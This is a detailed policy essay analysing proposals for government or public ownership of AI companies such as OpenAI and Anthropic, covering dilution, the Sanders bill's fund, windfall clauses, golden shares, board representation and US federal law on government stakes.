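Microsoft would lose about $16.9 billion in a 5% issue. It would have owed 21% federal tax on that gain if it had ever sold, so the Treasury gives up roughly $3.5 billion of future revenue to get Microsoft's part. The Foundation generally pays no income tax, so the Treasury gains more per dollar by diluting the charity than by diluting Microsoft, which supporters of a public stake presumably don't intend.

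OpenAI could avoid the problem by issuing extra shares to the Foundation at the same time. If the government got 5% and the Foundation stayed at 26%, the other holders' combined stake would fall from 74% to 69%. That is a reduction of 6.8%, slightly more than the 5% reduction they would face if the Foundation were diluted too. If the government got 50%, their stake would fall from 74% to 24%, a reduction of about two-thirds instead of half.

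The Foundation's warrant, which depends on a tenfold rise in the share price, could also lose value. A free issue that doubled the number of shares would halve the price of each one, so the company would have to become twenty times as valuable, rather than ten, to reach the trigger. Warrants often have terms that correct for this kind of issue, and the Foundation would want to be sure its own does.

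### Capped returns and the claim above the cap

These calculations assume that a 5% stake will be worth 5% of the company, however valuable the company becomes. That would have been wrong under the profit cap OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025, because the cap could stop a stake from growing in value.

An early investor who put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times would receive whatever the investment paid, up to $1 billion. The holder of the claim above the cap would receive any amount beyond that.

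| Uncapped payout *X* | Capped investor receives | Holder of the claim above the cap receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (10 times) | $100 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $2 billion (200 times) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 billion (1,000 times) | $1 billion | $9 billion |

The claim above the cap pays nothing in most futures, but it can still be worth more than the capped investor's claim. Suppose a $10 million investment, capped at 100 times, has a 95% chance of returning 10 times and a 5% chance of returning 1,000 times. The capped investor can expect 0.95 × $100 million + 0.05 × $1 billion, or $145 million. The holder of the claim above the cap can expect 0.05 × $9 billion, or $450 million. If the chance of the larger return were 1%, the figures would be $109 million and $90 million, so which claim is worth more depends heavily on a probability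 that nobody knows.

Which kind of public stake someone should want depends on their reason for wanting one. Someone who mainly fears that a single company will earn a large part of the world's income should want the claim on returns above the cap. Someone who wants modest payments soon should want ordinary shares. A government that accepted 5% of the capped units in the old OpenAI would have had the wrong asset for the first purpose, because its return would have stopped growing just as the company became enormously rich.

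Returns on ordinary OpenAI shares are no longer capped, but a government could still ask for something like the old claim, such as a warrant to buy 5% of the company at a valuation of $12.5 trillion, ten times today's. If OpenAI reached $20 trillion, the warrant would pay 5% of the extra $7.5 trillion, or $375 billion, ignoring the small dilution from the warrant itself. Below $12.5 trillion, it would pay nothing. Existing shareholders who think such growth is unlikely should find the warrant much easier to accept than giving away a 5% stake now, worth $62.5 billion.

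### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues at Oxford, applied similar reasoning to profits instead of shares. It proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extreme profits, defined as a fraction of world economic output. The obligation would rise in steps as profits grew.

If the threshold is 1% of world output, currently about $1.2 trillion a year, and the company owes 20% of anything it earns above that, it would donate $200 billion in a year when it earned $2.2 trillion. It would donate nothing if it earned $1 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year.

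The clause depends on developers signing before anyone knows which of them will win. At that point signing has a low expected cost, because each developer probably won't ever have to pay, and it earns some goodwill. Once a developer has won, it would have every reason to refuse. The clause doesn't change who owns or controls the company, and the money need not go to any one government.

A windfall clause is easier to evade than a shareholding. A company could keep its reported profits below the threshold by spending more on data centers, or move profits to an affiliate that never signed. A company earning more than 1% of the world's income would also be hard to take to court. If the clause were the public's only claim, the public would get nothing from an AI industry that was very profitable but stayed below the threshold. It would need ordinary shares or taxes to receive any of those profits.

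### The Sanders bill's $1,000

The U.S. Senate summary of the Sanders bill estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person.

A fund that owns half of each company would need companies worth $14 trillion altogether to hold $7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $3 trillion, so the fund's half would be $1.5 trillion. At 5%, that would pay about $220 a person, so most of the promised $1,000 would have to come from chipmakers and owners of data centers. Nvidia, which ABC News valued at $3.6 trillion in November, would contribute more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

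The bill doesn't guarantee anyone a check. It authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less the cost of running the fund, and Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. The average covers only a single fiscal year, so the payout would follow the stock market closely. A lasting 30% fall in AI shares would cut a $1,030 payment to about $720. The summary's claim that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. As a half-owner, it would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

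#### Where the cash would come from

A share can rise in value for years without producing any money to hand out. Dividends would give the fund cash, but they go to every holder of the same kind of share. To send the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, half of it to their private shareholders.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could come close to paying a 5% dividend, which would exceed either company's entire annualized revenue. At Anthropic it would cost $87.5 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At OpenAI it would cost $62.5 billion a year, and Deutscher cites a Financial Times report that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of the same quarter.

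Anthropic has about $131 billion in cash by Mowshowitz's count, but it has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Its IPO filing rules out dividends in the near future, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers.

The fund could instead sell shares, but the U.S. Senate bill is unclear about whether it may. The bill says that no distribution "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the fund's shares. On a strict reading, Congress can only spend what the companies pay in dividends, and for now the $1,000 would be much closer to zero. A looser reading is that the clause only prevents Congress from forcing a sale, so the commission that runs the fund could still choose to sell.

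If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, it would own 47.5% of each company after one year and about 30% after ten. If share prices rose 8% a year, the dollar value of its remaining shares would still grow by about 2.6% a year. But the public's share of the votes would fall below half almost at once, and Sanders wants the votes as much as the money.

In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) sees a contradiction at the center of the bill, because the government can use its shares to influence the companies or sell them to pay households, but it can't keep doing both. Cameron adds that forcing growing companies to pay large dividends would slow the growth that the fund is supposed to capture. Cameron also argues that the fund would not be worth $7 trillion once investors had watched the government take half of every company with the stated aim of being able to slow it down.

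The last point seems right that prices would fall, though no one can say by how much. The supposed contradiction is less general than Cameron suggests. Owners of mature companies get both dividends and votes. At Anthropic, the fund could separate income from votes even now, because it would also receive special shares like those of the trust and the founders, which carry votes but no economic rights. It could sell its ordinary Anthropic shares for cash and lose little of its say over the board.

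The Treasury could also borrow the $350 billion each year and count on the fund's growth to cover the debt. Households would get their checks and the public would keep its shares. But taxpayers would owe interest however the AI companies performed, and a fall in share prices would leave them with the debt and a smaller fund.

### Getting the money to households

The Alaska Permanent Fund, the model for both Altman's 5% plan and the Sanders bill, has paid dividends for decades without trouble. It receives cash from oil royalties and invests it in stocks, bonds and property around the world, any of which it can sell. It exists to turn one risky asset into many safer ones. An AI fund that had to keep its shares could not spread its risk this way. It would depend on the price of those shares, much as a state that kept its oil field would depend on the price of oil.

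Alaska also has far more money per person.

| Fund | Assets | Assets per resident | 5% of assets per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $89 billion | About $120,000 | About $6,000 |
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion (estimate) | About $20,600 | About $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $150 billion | $441 | $22 |

Even so, Alaskans got only $1,000 each in 2025, after dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. Most of what the state draws from the fund now pays for public services, and politicians set the dividend in the yearly budget. Congress would have the same freedom under the Sanders bill, so an American AI dividend might well vary as much with budget negotiations as with the companies' performance.

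The AI companies' own proposals are less detailed. OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund is close to the Alaskan design but has no settled source of assets, which are the expensive part. Anthropic's paper had two ideas. One was a national sovereign wealth fund with stakes in AI, meant to spread the industry's wealth and also to "shape the sector's behavior," a phrase Sanders put into the bill's findings. The other, as Axios reports, was "universal pre-distributive capital accounts," with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. Pre-distribution means giving people assets early so that they earn some of the returns themselves, rather than taxing those returns later and sharing out the revenue.

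Personal accounts partly solve the cash problem, because each owner can decide when to sell, but the people who most need money will sell first and miss any later growth. Trump Accounts, which Bessent favored for holding the shares, are for Americans under 18, so a ten-year-old with wealthy parents could benefit while a 50-year-old translator who loses work to AI would get nothing. Anthropic's priority rule fits the purpose better, although somebody would have to decide which jobs count as exposed, with a lot of money at stake for the people included or excluded.

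Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute." According to Quartz, every citizen would get an allowance of AI tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models, and could spend, sell or donate them. A company can supply tokens without having profits, dividends or a share price, so this is the only one of these plans that an unprofitable developer could start immediately. But people would have to sell their tokens to get cash. The price would drop if everyone tried to sell at once, and drop further as computing got cheaper. Quartz describes the plan as a roundabout basic income that gives the companies a cut.

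### Shares or a profits tax

The federal corporate tax already gives the government a claim on 21% of every AI company's profits, somewhat like a shareholding with no votes. If a company earns $100 in taxable profit, the Treasury takes $21 and $79 is left for the shareholders, now or later. A 5% shareholder's part is $3.95, so over the long run, giving the government 5% of a company is worth about as much as raising that company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. A 50% stake is worth $39.50, which is like raising the rate to 60.5%.

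A 5% stake is worth close to four percentage points of tax, so it is reasonable to ask why the government should take shares at all. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, said, "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax produces cash that the Treasury can send to households the same year, and it doesn't require anyone to value a private company, decide when to sell or sit on a board. Congress can also adjust the rate as it learns more.

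A general profits tax can also reach many more companies, including those that use AI. Nobody knows whether the developers will keep most of the money that AI makes. If competition forces OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sell their models cheaply, the gains will go to the banks, retailers and drug companies that use them, and to those companies' customers. A public stake in three or four developers would then be worth little, even if AI had done a great deal for the economy. This seems to me a harder problem for funds of every design than the lack of dividends, since dividends may come in time.

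The best argument for shares is that profits may come very late, or may never appear where the Treasury can tax them. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to documents that Lichtenberg cites. It will owe little or no tax on profits while it is losing money, and it can use past losses to reduce its taxes later. But its owners can sell shares today at a price that already includes the profits investors expect in the 2030s, and a government with shares could do the same. Such gains can come quickly. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, less than a year after the government bought in, though Axios notes that chip stocks in general had soared.

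Shares would also be harder to undo than a tax on AI profits. A future Congress could repeal the tax with a single vote, under pressure from an industry that by then might be much richer. It could also sell or return the shares, but giving up property that voters already own, and that may already be paying them, would be more visible. A company can shrink its American tax bill by moving profits to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, but a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on the whole group's earnings.

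Two other taxes would avoid the wait for profits. The government could tax tokens, so that a company would owe money whenever its models were used, even while it was losing money. Users, including schools and small businesses, would bear part of the cost, and the tax would discourage all uses, including useful ones. Alternatively, the government could collect a small one-time tax in shares and rely on the ordinary profits tax afterwards. A one-time tax on existing value does little to discourage future investment, provided investors believe it will not be repeated. The Sanders bill would give them reason to doubt that, because it also taxes later share issues and companies that grow large enough to qualify.

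## How shares or special rights become board seats and vetoes

The size of a government's stake has been a poor guide to how many directors it chooses. The US government has picked a fifth of one company's board while owning none of its shares, and has bought almost a tenth of another company without getting a board seat.

| Company | Government's stake | Directors it could choose | Other powers |
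|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank of the United States, 1816 to 1836 | 20% | 5 of 25 | No vote on the other 20 |
| Comsat, a satellite company, from 1962 | None | 3 of 15 | None as an owner |
| AIG, 2009 to 2011 | About 78%, held by a trust | The whole board, through the trustees' votes | A majority shareholder's votes |
| Intel, from 2025 | 9.9% | None | Must usually vote with the board |
| US Steel, from 2025 | One share with no economic rights | 1 | Vetoes over a list of decisions |

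### What 5% would elect

In most American companies, a 5% shareholder elects no directors, because whoever has the most votes can fill every seat. Some charters allow cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder give all its votes to one candidate. If *n* seats are open, a holder with a fraction *v* of the shares can give one candidate *nv* votes. The other holders can keep that candidate out only by giving *n* rivals at least as many votes each, and the most they can give each rival is 1 − *v* votes. The holder is therefore sure of a seat if *v* is more than 1/(*n* + 1). With three open seats, that means more than 25%. A 5% holder would need at least 20 seats to be open at once.

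Neither method would help at OpenAI, where the Foundation's special Class N stock carries the right to choose the directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole," but not its power to remove them. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates that includes a former OpenAI employee, explains that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

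A government with 5% would have a small say in a vote to remove a director. Issuing new shares to the government would reduce the Foundation's stake to 24.7%, and the Foundation would need just over 33.3% to block a removal. Together they would hold 29.7%, so they would still need an ally with another 3.7%. If the other shareholders removed a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

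OpenAI could create a new class of shares that lets the government elect a director, but the Foundation would have to approve it in writing. The Foundation would also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to end its sole right to appoint directors. It would be much easier for the Foundation to appoint someone the government suggested, which requires no new shares, though the Foundation could later remove that person.

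At Anthropic, the government's voting power would depend on which class of shares it received. Class N shares would give it no general vote. If it received new Class A shares equal to 5% of the whole company, and about 30% of the older stock was Class N, it would have about 7% of Class A and 3.5% of the general vote. The founders, with 50.1% of that vote, would still decide all three seats open to it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would fill the other four.

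If the founders' special share lapsed, the government would have about 7% of the votes for those three seats. Cumulative voting would still not help it much, because the seats would come up for election in different years, and the formula's threshold for a single open seat is half the votes.

### Intel's promise to vote with the board

The government gets no board seat at Intel and no special rights to information, as Intel announced. Its shares are ordinary voting shares, but under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and every proposal the board recommends, and against any proposal the board does not recommend.

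There are three exceptions. The department can vote as it likes on anything that would break the agreement, make the agreement materially harder for Intel to keep, or end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception could be broad. It might well cover a proposed sale of Intel's factories to a foreign buyer, and the government could then cast its 9.9% of the votes against the sale.

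A government that promises to vote with the board favors the existing directors. If shareholders tried to replace Intel's directors and everyone voted, the board would start with 9.9% of the votes, and its opponents would need about 55.5% of the rest to win instead of half. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors. The government also could not sell its shares for a year, and after that could sell them only through broadly distributed offerings, so a hostile bidder could not buy the whole block.

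If the government held shares in OpenAI on the same terms, it would normally have to help the Foundation block any attempt to remove a director. At Anthropic, it would vote with a board chosen entirely by the trust and the founders. A company that feared political interference might find a 5% shareholder on these terms attractive.

Terms that make the government a passive shareholder do not restrict what officials do outside shareholder meetings. Lutnick called other chief executives about buying Intel's chips, though the government had no seat on Intel's board. Intel warned investors about the government's "substantial additional powers" over the laws and regulations that affect the company.

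### The US Steel golden share

The government owns almost none of US Steel but has a great deal of power over it. US Steel issued the government one share of a new Class G preferred stock when Nippon Steel completed its purchase of the company on 18 June 2025. The law firm Cravath cites media reports that the government cannot sell or transfer this share and earns nothing from it.

The share gives the government one director and a set of vetoes. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, reproduce the companies' list of decisions that need consent:

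- cutting the investment that Nippon Steel promised
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- reincorporating outside the United States
- moving production or jobs abroad
- making a material acquisition of a competing American business
- taking certain decisions about plant closures, trade, labor and foreign sourcing.

S&P Global (2025) reports that Nippon Steel promised nearly $11 billion of investment by 2028. It also reports that US Steel may not close, idle or sell its Granite City, Illinois, plant before 18 June 2027, or its other plants before 18 June 2035, with exceptions for temporary shutdowns and natural disasters. Under the charter, anything the company does without a required consent is void from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*.

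The veto belongs to Trump personally, or to someone he designates, while he is president. After that, it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The next president would have to act through them, but this makes less difference than it might seem because their heads answer to the president.

The government used its new position within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop operating in November, though it planned to keep paying them. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick called the chief executive, refused to allow the shutdown and warned that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed the decision within days.

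Unnamed sources described the call, but the company confirmed the reversal. US Steel may have hoped that paying the workers would keep it within the terms of the deal, or that the shutdown would count as temporary. The threat was enough to make the company reverse course, so nobody had to settle what the terms meant.

Trump did not fill the board seat until 20 November, when he appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director in a public letter, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025). William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, received the veto powers. Both appointments last only while the two remain government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had said the seat was for an independent director. Since Shapiro works for the government, "independent" must mean independent of US Steel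 and Nippon Steel. The president may also be able to reject the choices for the other two independent seats, according to an unnamed source quoted by Fortune (2025).

Some lawyers think the arrangement is less radical than it looks. The US Steel deal needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on such reviews, told S&P Global that the golden share works much like the committee's usual conditions, which already include keeping operations in the country and seating a director the government approves. Cooley and colleagues are more worried, pointing out that nothing stops the committee from demanding a golden share in other deals and that the US Steel share never expires.

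A golden share in an AI company could carry vetoes over moving its headquarters abroad, selling control to a foreign buyer or changing its stated mission. These decisions are rare and easy to define, like closing a steel plant. A veto over releasing models would be much harder to administer, because the official who held it would have to judge several technical cases a year, with competitors moving ahead during every delay. A veto also lets the government block a company's action but not choose what the company does instead. If the government wanted OpenAI to spend more on safety research, a veto over releases would be useful mainly as a threat.

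A golden share in OpenAI would probably need the OpenAI Foundation's consent, even if the share carried no vote on directors. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the company's charter that would disproportionately harm its rights, and a government veto over the mission or safety decisions might do that.

### Observers

An observer attends board meetings and receives the directors' papers but has no vote. A company can grant observer rights by contract, without issuing shares, so they are probably the easiest kind of access for a government to obtain.

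OpenAI already has a board observer whose committee has unusual power. Under the California agreement, the chair of the Foundation's safety committee, currently Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair gets everything the directors regularly receive and any additional information they are given about safety. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release and all the voting directors want it.

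A government observer would have the same view of the company but not the committee's backing. That view could still be valuable, since officials now depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them. The observer would need time and technical help to make sense of the information. Not For Private Gain argues that the safety committee itself needs similar support, because part-time directors can't effectively oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts.

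### The trust that voted the AIG shares

The government can also own shares and let someone else vote them. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008, it required an equity stake of about 77.9%. The shares went to a trust for the sole benefit of the Treasury, according to the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions*. The bank set up the trust on 16 January 2009, and AIG issued the stock to it on 4 March.

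Three trustees held the votes: Jill Considine, former chair of a large securities clearinghouse; Chester Feldberg, former chairman of Barclays Americas; and Douglas Foshee, chief executive of an energy company. The New York Fed said the trust agreement gave them "absolute discretion and control" over the stock, subject to the agreement's terms, so they could have replaced AIG's entire board without asking the Treasury.

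The reason was a conflict of interest. The Federal Reserve supervises banks and sets interest rates, and it might have been tempted to favor a giant insurer that it also controlled. The New York Fed therefore gave up any say over how the trustees voted. But it still appointed them, in consultation with the Treasury, so they owed their positions to the two institutions that most wanted AIG to repay its debts. Critics questioned their independence at the time, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Capital Injections*. The trust lasted until 14 January 2011, when it converted its stock into ordinary shares and handed them to the Treasury, which later sold them at a profit.

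A similar trust could hold a public stake in an AI company, which would settle who votes if the shares end up in millions of personal accounts. But the AIG trustees had power because they held more than three-quarters of the votes. Trustees with 5% of OpenAI could vote however they chose, but they would not have enough votes to elect a director. The AIG trustees also had the simple aim of protecting the value of the taxpayers' stake. Trustees of an AI stake might have to weigh its value against safety, and the trust agreement would have to specify how.

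### The Sanders bill's commission

The Sanders bill would give the votes to a new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate its seven members to five-year terms, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

The president would have to choose commissioners from lists submitted by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labor, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair and for the experts in fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. But the minority leaders would submit no lists, so a party that held the White House and both houses of Congress could fill four seats with its own members and the rest with sympathetic independents.

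The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Commissioners could not own any part of a covered AI company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving office. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

The text gives the president 30 days to nominate someone after receiving a list but sets no deadline for the lists, so a congressional leader could keep a place empty by not sending one. Commissioners' terms are not staggered, so the whole commission could turn over at about the same time. One clause bars commissioners from sitting on AI companies' boards, but another requires a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board" has done. That phrase presumably refers to the representatives the commission sends to the boards.

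The commission would have to seat as many of these representatives as its shares allowed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* interprets this as a number of seats in proportion to the government's stake. The U.S. Senate text goes further, requiring "the largest number" the shares entitle the fund to elect. In a company with ordinary voting, a holder of half the shares ties if every other shareholder votes the other way, and wins every seat, not just half, if a few of them don't vote. Since some shareholders in a listed company nearly always fail to vote, this duty could often mean electing the entire board.

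The representatives would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so conflicts with shareholders' financial interests. The commission also could not use its votes in ways that coordinate how rival companies compete. That rule is meant to prevent a government-run cartel, but it might also stop the commission from making OpenAI and Anthropic delay dangerous models at the same time, which is one of the more useful things a common owner could do.

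#### Half of the trust's share and half of the founders'

At Anthropic, the Treasury would become an equal partner in the trust's Class T shares and the founders' Class F shares. The consequences have to be inferred from the bill and from the description of the shares in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), because neither document addresses this situation. A court might read them differently.

Class F carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares it contains, so the founders and the Treasury would each have 25.05% through it. The Treasury would also have half of Class A.

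| Holder | General vote now | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, through Class F | 50.1% | 25.05% |
| Existing holders of Class A | 49.9% | 24.95% |
| Treasury, through Class F | 0 | 25.05% |
| Treasury, through Class A | 0 | 24.95% |

The Treasury would have exactly 50% of the general vote. The founders could stop it from filling the three general seats only by forcing a tie, which would require every other Class A holder to vote with them. They would probably lose all three seats.

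The trust and the commission would each hold half of Class T, which elects the other four directors. If they backed different people, neither could elect anyone or remove a sitting director. Under Delaware's default rule, directors stay in office until someone succeeds them, so a deadlock would at first favor the trust, whose four directors would keep their majority.

The trust could lose its advantage as those directors resigned or died. If two left and the commission blocked their replacements, the remaining two would be outnumbered by three directors chosen by the government. The outcome would depend largely on whether Anthropic's charter let the remaining Class T directors fill the empty seats themselves. A Delaware court can also appoint a custodian when shareholders are too divided to elect directors. The trust and the commission might prefer to avoid such a deadlock by agreeing on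 two directors each, but the bill doesn't require them to.

On the same reading, the problem would be worse at OpenAI. The Treasury would receive half of the Class N stock with or without the Foundation's approval. That stock elects the whole board, so the Foundation and the commission would have to agree on every seat.

The bill's 60% penalty for underpaying the tax would end these deadlocks by letting the commission outvote the trust at Anthropic and the Foundation at OpenAI. A company with a special class of share would have an unusually strong reason to pay in full. Sanders could avoid the problem by exempting share classes that have no economic rights, or by adding a tiebreaker. Germany has such a tiebreaker for large companies, where employees elect half the supervisory board. The chair has a second vote in a tie, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree.

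### Government directors at the Second Bank and Comsat

The United States has put presidential appointees on the boards of private companies before, with disappointing results. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, and the government bought a fifth of its stock. The president appointed five of the 25 directors with the Senate's approval. Private shareholders elected the other 20, and the government had no vote in that election.

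By 1833, President Andrew Jackson was trying to destroy the bank, and Nicholas Biddle, its president, was fighting back. Biddle had first joined the board as a government director. Four of the government's directors complained that he spent the bank's money on political publicity and kept them off the committees that made the important decisions. The other directors outvoted them, so they could not change either practice.

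They did have access to some of the bank's records, though, and reported what they found to Jackson. Their report became part of his public case for moving the government's deposits elsewhere that autumn. The Senate, where Biddle had more friends, refused to confirm the four for another term. The seats gave the government information but almost no control, and the information was useful because Jackson had a separate power over the deposits.

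Congress addressed the committee problem in its next large experiment, the Union Pacific Railroad. An 1864 law gave the company five government directors and a place for at least one of them on every committee. The railroad's insiders still enriched themselves in the Crédit Mobilier scandal by having the company overpay a construction firm they owned.

Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, is a closer parallel to AI because it was a private company with a new technology of great strategic importance. Under the 1962 law that created it, telephone and telegraph companies elected six directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. The government owned no shares, but the president's three directors would have decided any vote in which the two groups of shareholder-elected directors opposed each other six to six.

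There is little sign that they ever had such an effect. The law gave them the same duties as other directors, with no veto and no requirement to report to anyone. President Lyndon Johnson's early choices included George Meany, the head of the country's main labor federation, and Frederic Donner, the chairman of General Motors, who both had demanding jobs elsewhere. The government influenced Comsat mostly from outside, through the Federal Communications Commission's regulation and the State Department's role in foreign negotiations.

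These cases are old, and none involved a government majority, but they give reason to doubt that one or two public directors would change how an AI company behaves. Such directors would at least need seats on the most important committees, staff who understand the technology, and someone in government with the power to act on what they learn.

### Directors chosen by the public

Some reformers want a public majority instead. Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan in 2026, supports the Sanders bill, but his campaign's AI plan, *First, Do No Harm*, would go further by requiring frontier AI companies to give "50%+1" of their board seats to people the public appoints or elects. That means at least four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. The trust already fills four, so either it would lose its majority or the public would have to choose the trustees.

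A public majority would avoid the weakness of the five directors at the Second Bank, whom the others could always outvote. But the plan leaves open whether the public would elect these directors or an official would appoint them. If the president appointed them, control of the leading AI companies could change with each new president. If voters elected them, most people would be choosing between candidates they had never heard of, and the companies would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on the campaigns.

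The first precedent El-Sayed's campaign cites in defense of the idea is Norway, which it says "holds board seats" in the energy company Equinor, "not just stock." This is misleading. The Norwegian state has no reserved seats on Equinor's board, and its great influence over who runs the company comes from its 67% stake. Shareholders elect 12 of the 18 members of a corporate assembly, employees elect the other six, and the assembly elects the board. Norway also has a policy of keeping ministers and civil servants off the boards of its companies.

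The campaign also cites public utility commissions and the Federal Reserve. Utility commissions can block major decisions, but only as regulators, without seats on the utilities' boards. The Federal Reserve is a better precedent. Each of its twelve regional banks has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public. But private banks elect three of those six, and the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington appoint the other three, so public appointees are a minority on each board.

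The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes a more modest plan that companies could adopt without waiting for Congress. A rotating council of experts and ordinary citizens would consider a company's most contentious decisions. The council could hold a board seat or advise the company under a contract, and its decisions could be binding or non-binding. Separate juries of specialists could score how serious a model's social harms were where the acceptable limit was unclear.

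Rotating council members would be harder to lobby than a permanent director but would have less time to learn how the company works. With a single seat, they would be in the same position as the president's appointees at Comsat, unless the company had promised in advance to follow their decisions. Under the project's other, stronger suggestion, an outside organization committed to the company's mission would hold a golden share, which it could use to stop specific violations of that mission. This would work much like the US Steel share, except that the holder would not be a politician and could not also threaten the company with export controls.

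## What US federal law and the Constitution allow

A federal agency needs the legal power to own shares in an AI company before the government can vote them or put someone on the company's board. Congress has seldom granted that power expressly. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Peter Harrell (2025), a lawyer who served in the Biden White House, asks first whether a statute permits an agency to take the shares, and then whether a more general law forbids it. He concludes that the Trump administration's deals are probably lawful, mainly because Congress wrote the relevant statutes broadly.

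### The Government Corporation Control Act

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 is the general law most likely to forbid a government stake. Under the U.S. Code section *Establishing and acquiring corporations*, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. Congress passed the Act in response to agencies that had set up companies under state law to do government work with little oversight.

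The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies normally follow, has interpreted both parts of this rule. Its *Applicability of Government Corporation Control Act to "Gain Sharing Benefit" Agreement* (2000) concerned an agreement between NASA and Dreamtime, a start-up that planned to film the International Space Station. NASA was to receive cash payments that tracked the value of a quarter of the company's initial stock. The White House budget office objected that this was equivalent to owning non-voting shares. The Justice Department disagreed, because NASA would hold no stock and, as far as the department knew, had no one on the board. On this reasoning, a contract that paid the government 5% of OpenAI's growth in value would not violate the Act, although an agency would still need legal authority to sign it.

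The 2000 opinion said that an agency has acquired a company only if it has an ownership interest or legal control, but left open whether a small shareholding would count. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025) was more helpful to agencies that want small stakes, because it treated acquiring a company as obtaining a controlling interest. By that standard, the government has not acquired Intel with its 9.9% stake, and would not acquire OpenAI with a 5% stake.

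Even a controlling stake would break the rule only if the company then acted as an agency. To decide that, the Justice Department looks at who created the company, how far the government controls its operations, who funds it, and what it exists to do. Private founders created OpenAI and Anthropic, private investors fund them, and they mostly serve private customers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes bodies with legal authority to act for the United States from contractors that perform limited duties. Selling ChatGPT to the Pentagon therefore doesn't make OpenAI an agency.

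The Act would matter more if officials wanted a majority of the board or a golden share with wide powers over daily business. The Sanders bill would itself provide the specific authorization that the Act requires.

### Which powers could reach an AI developer

The administration has relied on several statutes that mention shares only vaguely or not at all. Most of them would be of little use against a developer that receives no federal grant.

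| Law | What it covers | Reach over a developer with no grant |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act | Financial help for making and researching semiconductors | None, unless the developer seeks help with chips |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Purchases and investment to expand production for national defense | Possible, but the president must show a need |
| Foreign-investment review | Conditions on foreign takeovers and some smaller investments | Only if a foreign investor is buying in |
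| Development Finance Corporation | Minority stakes that support development abroad | Possible for a project in another country |

The CHIPS Act authorizes the Commerce Department to give semiconductor companies financial assistance and to make contracts on whatever terms it thinks appropriate. To justify the Intel deal, the department has to treat buying shares as a form of assistance, a reading Harrell calls expansive but not implausible. In 2022 Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring the department to take shares or warrants from grant recipients, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. This gives opponents of the Intel deal only weak evidence that Congress did not want public ownership, because senators who opposed requiring the department to take shares might still have been willing to allow it.

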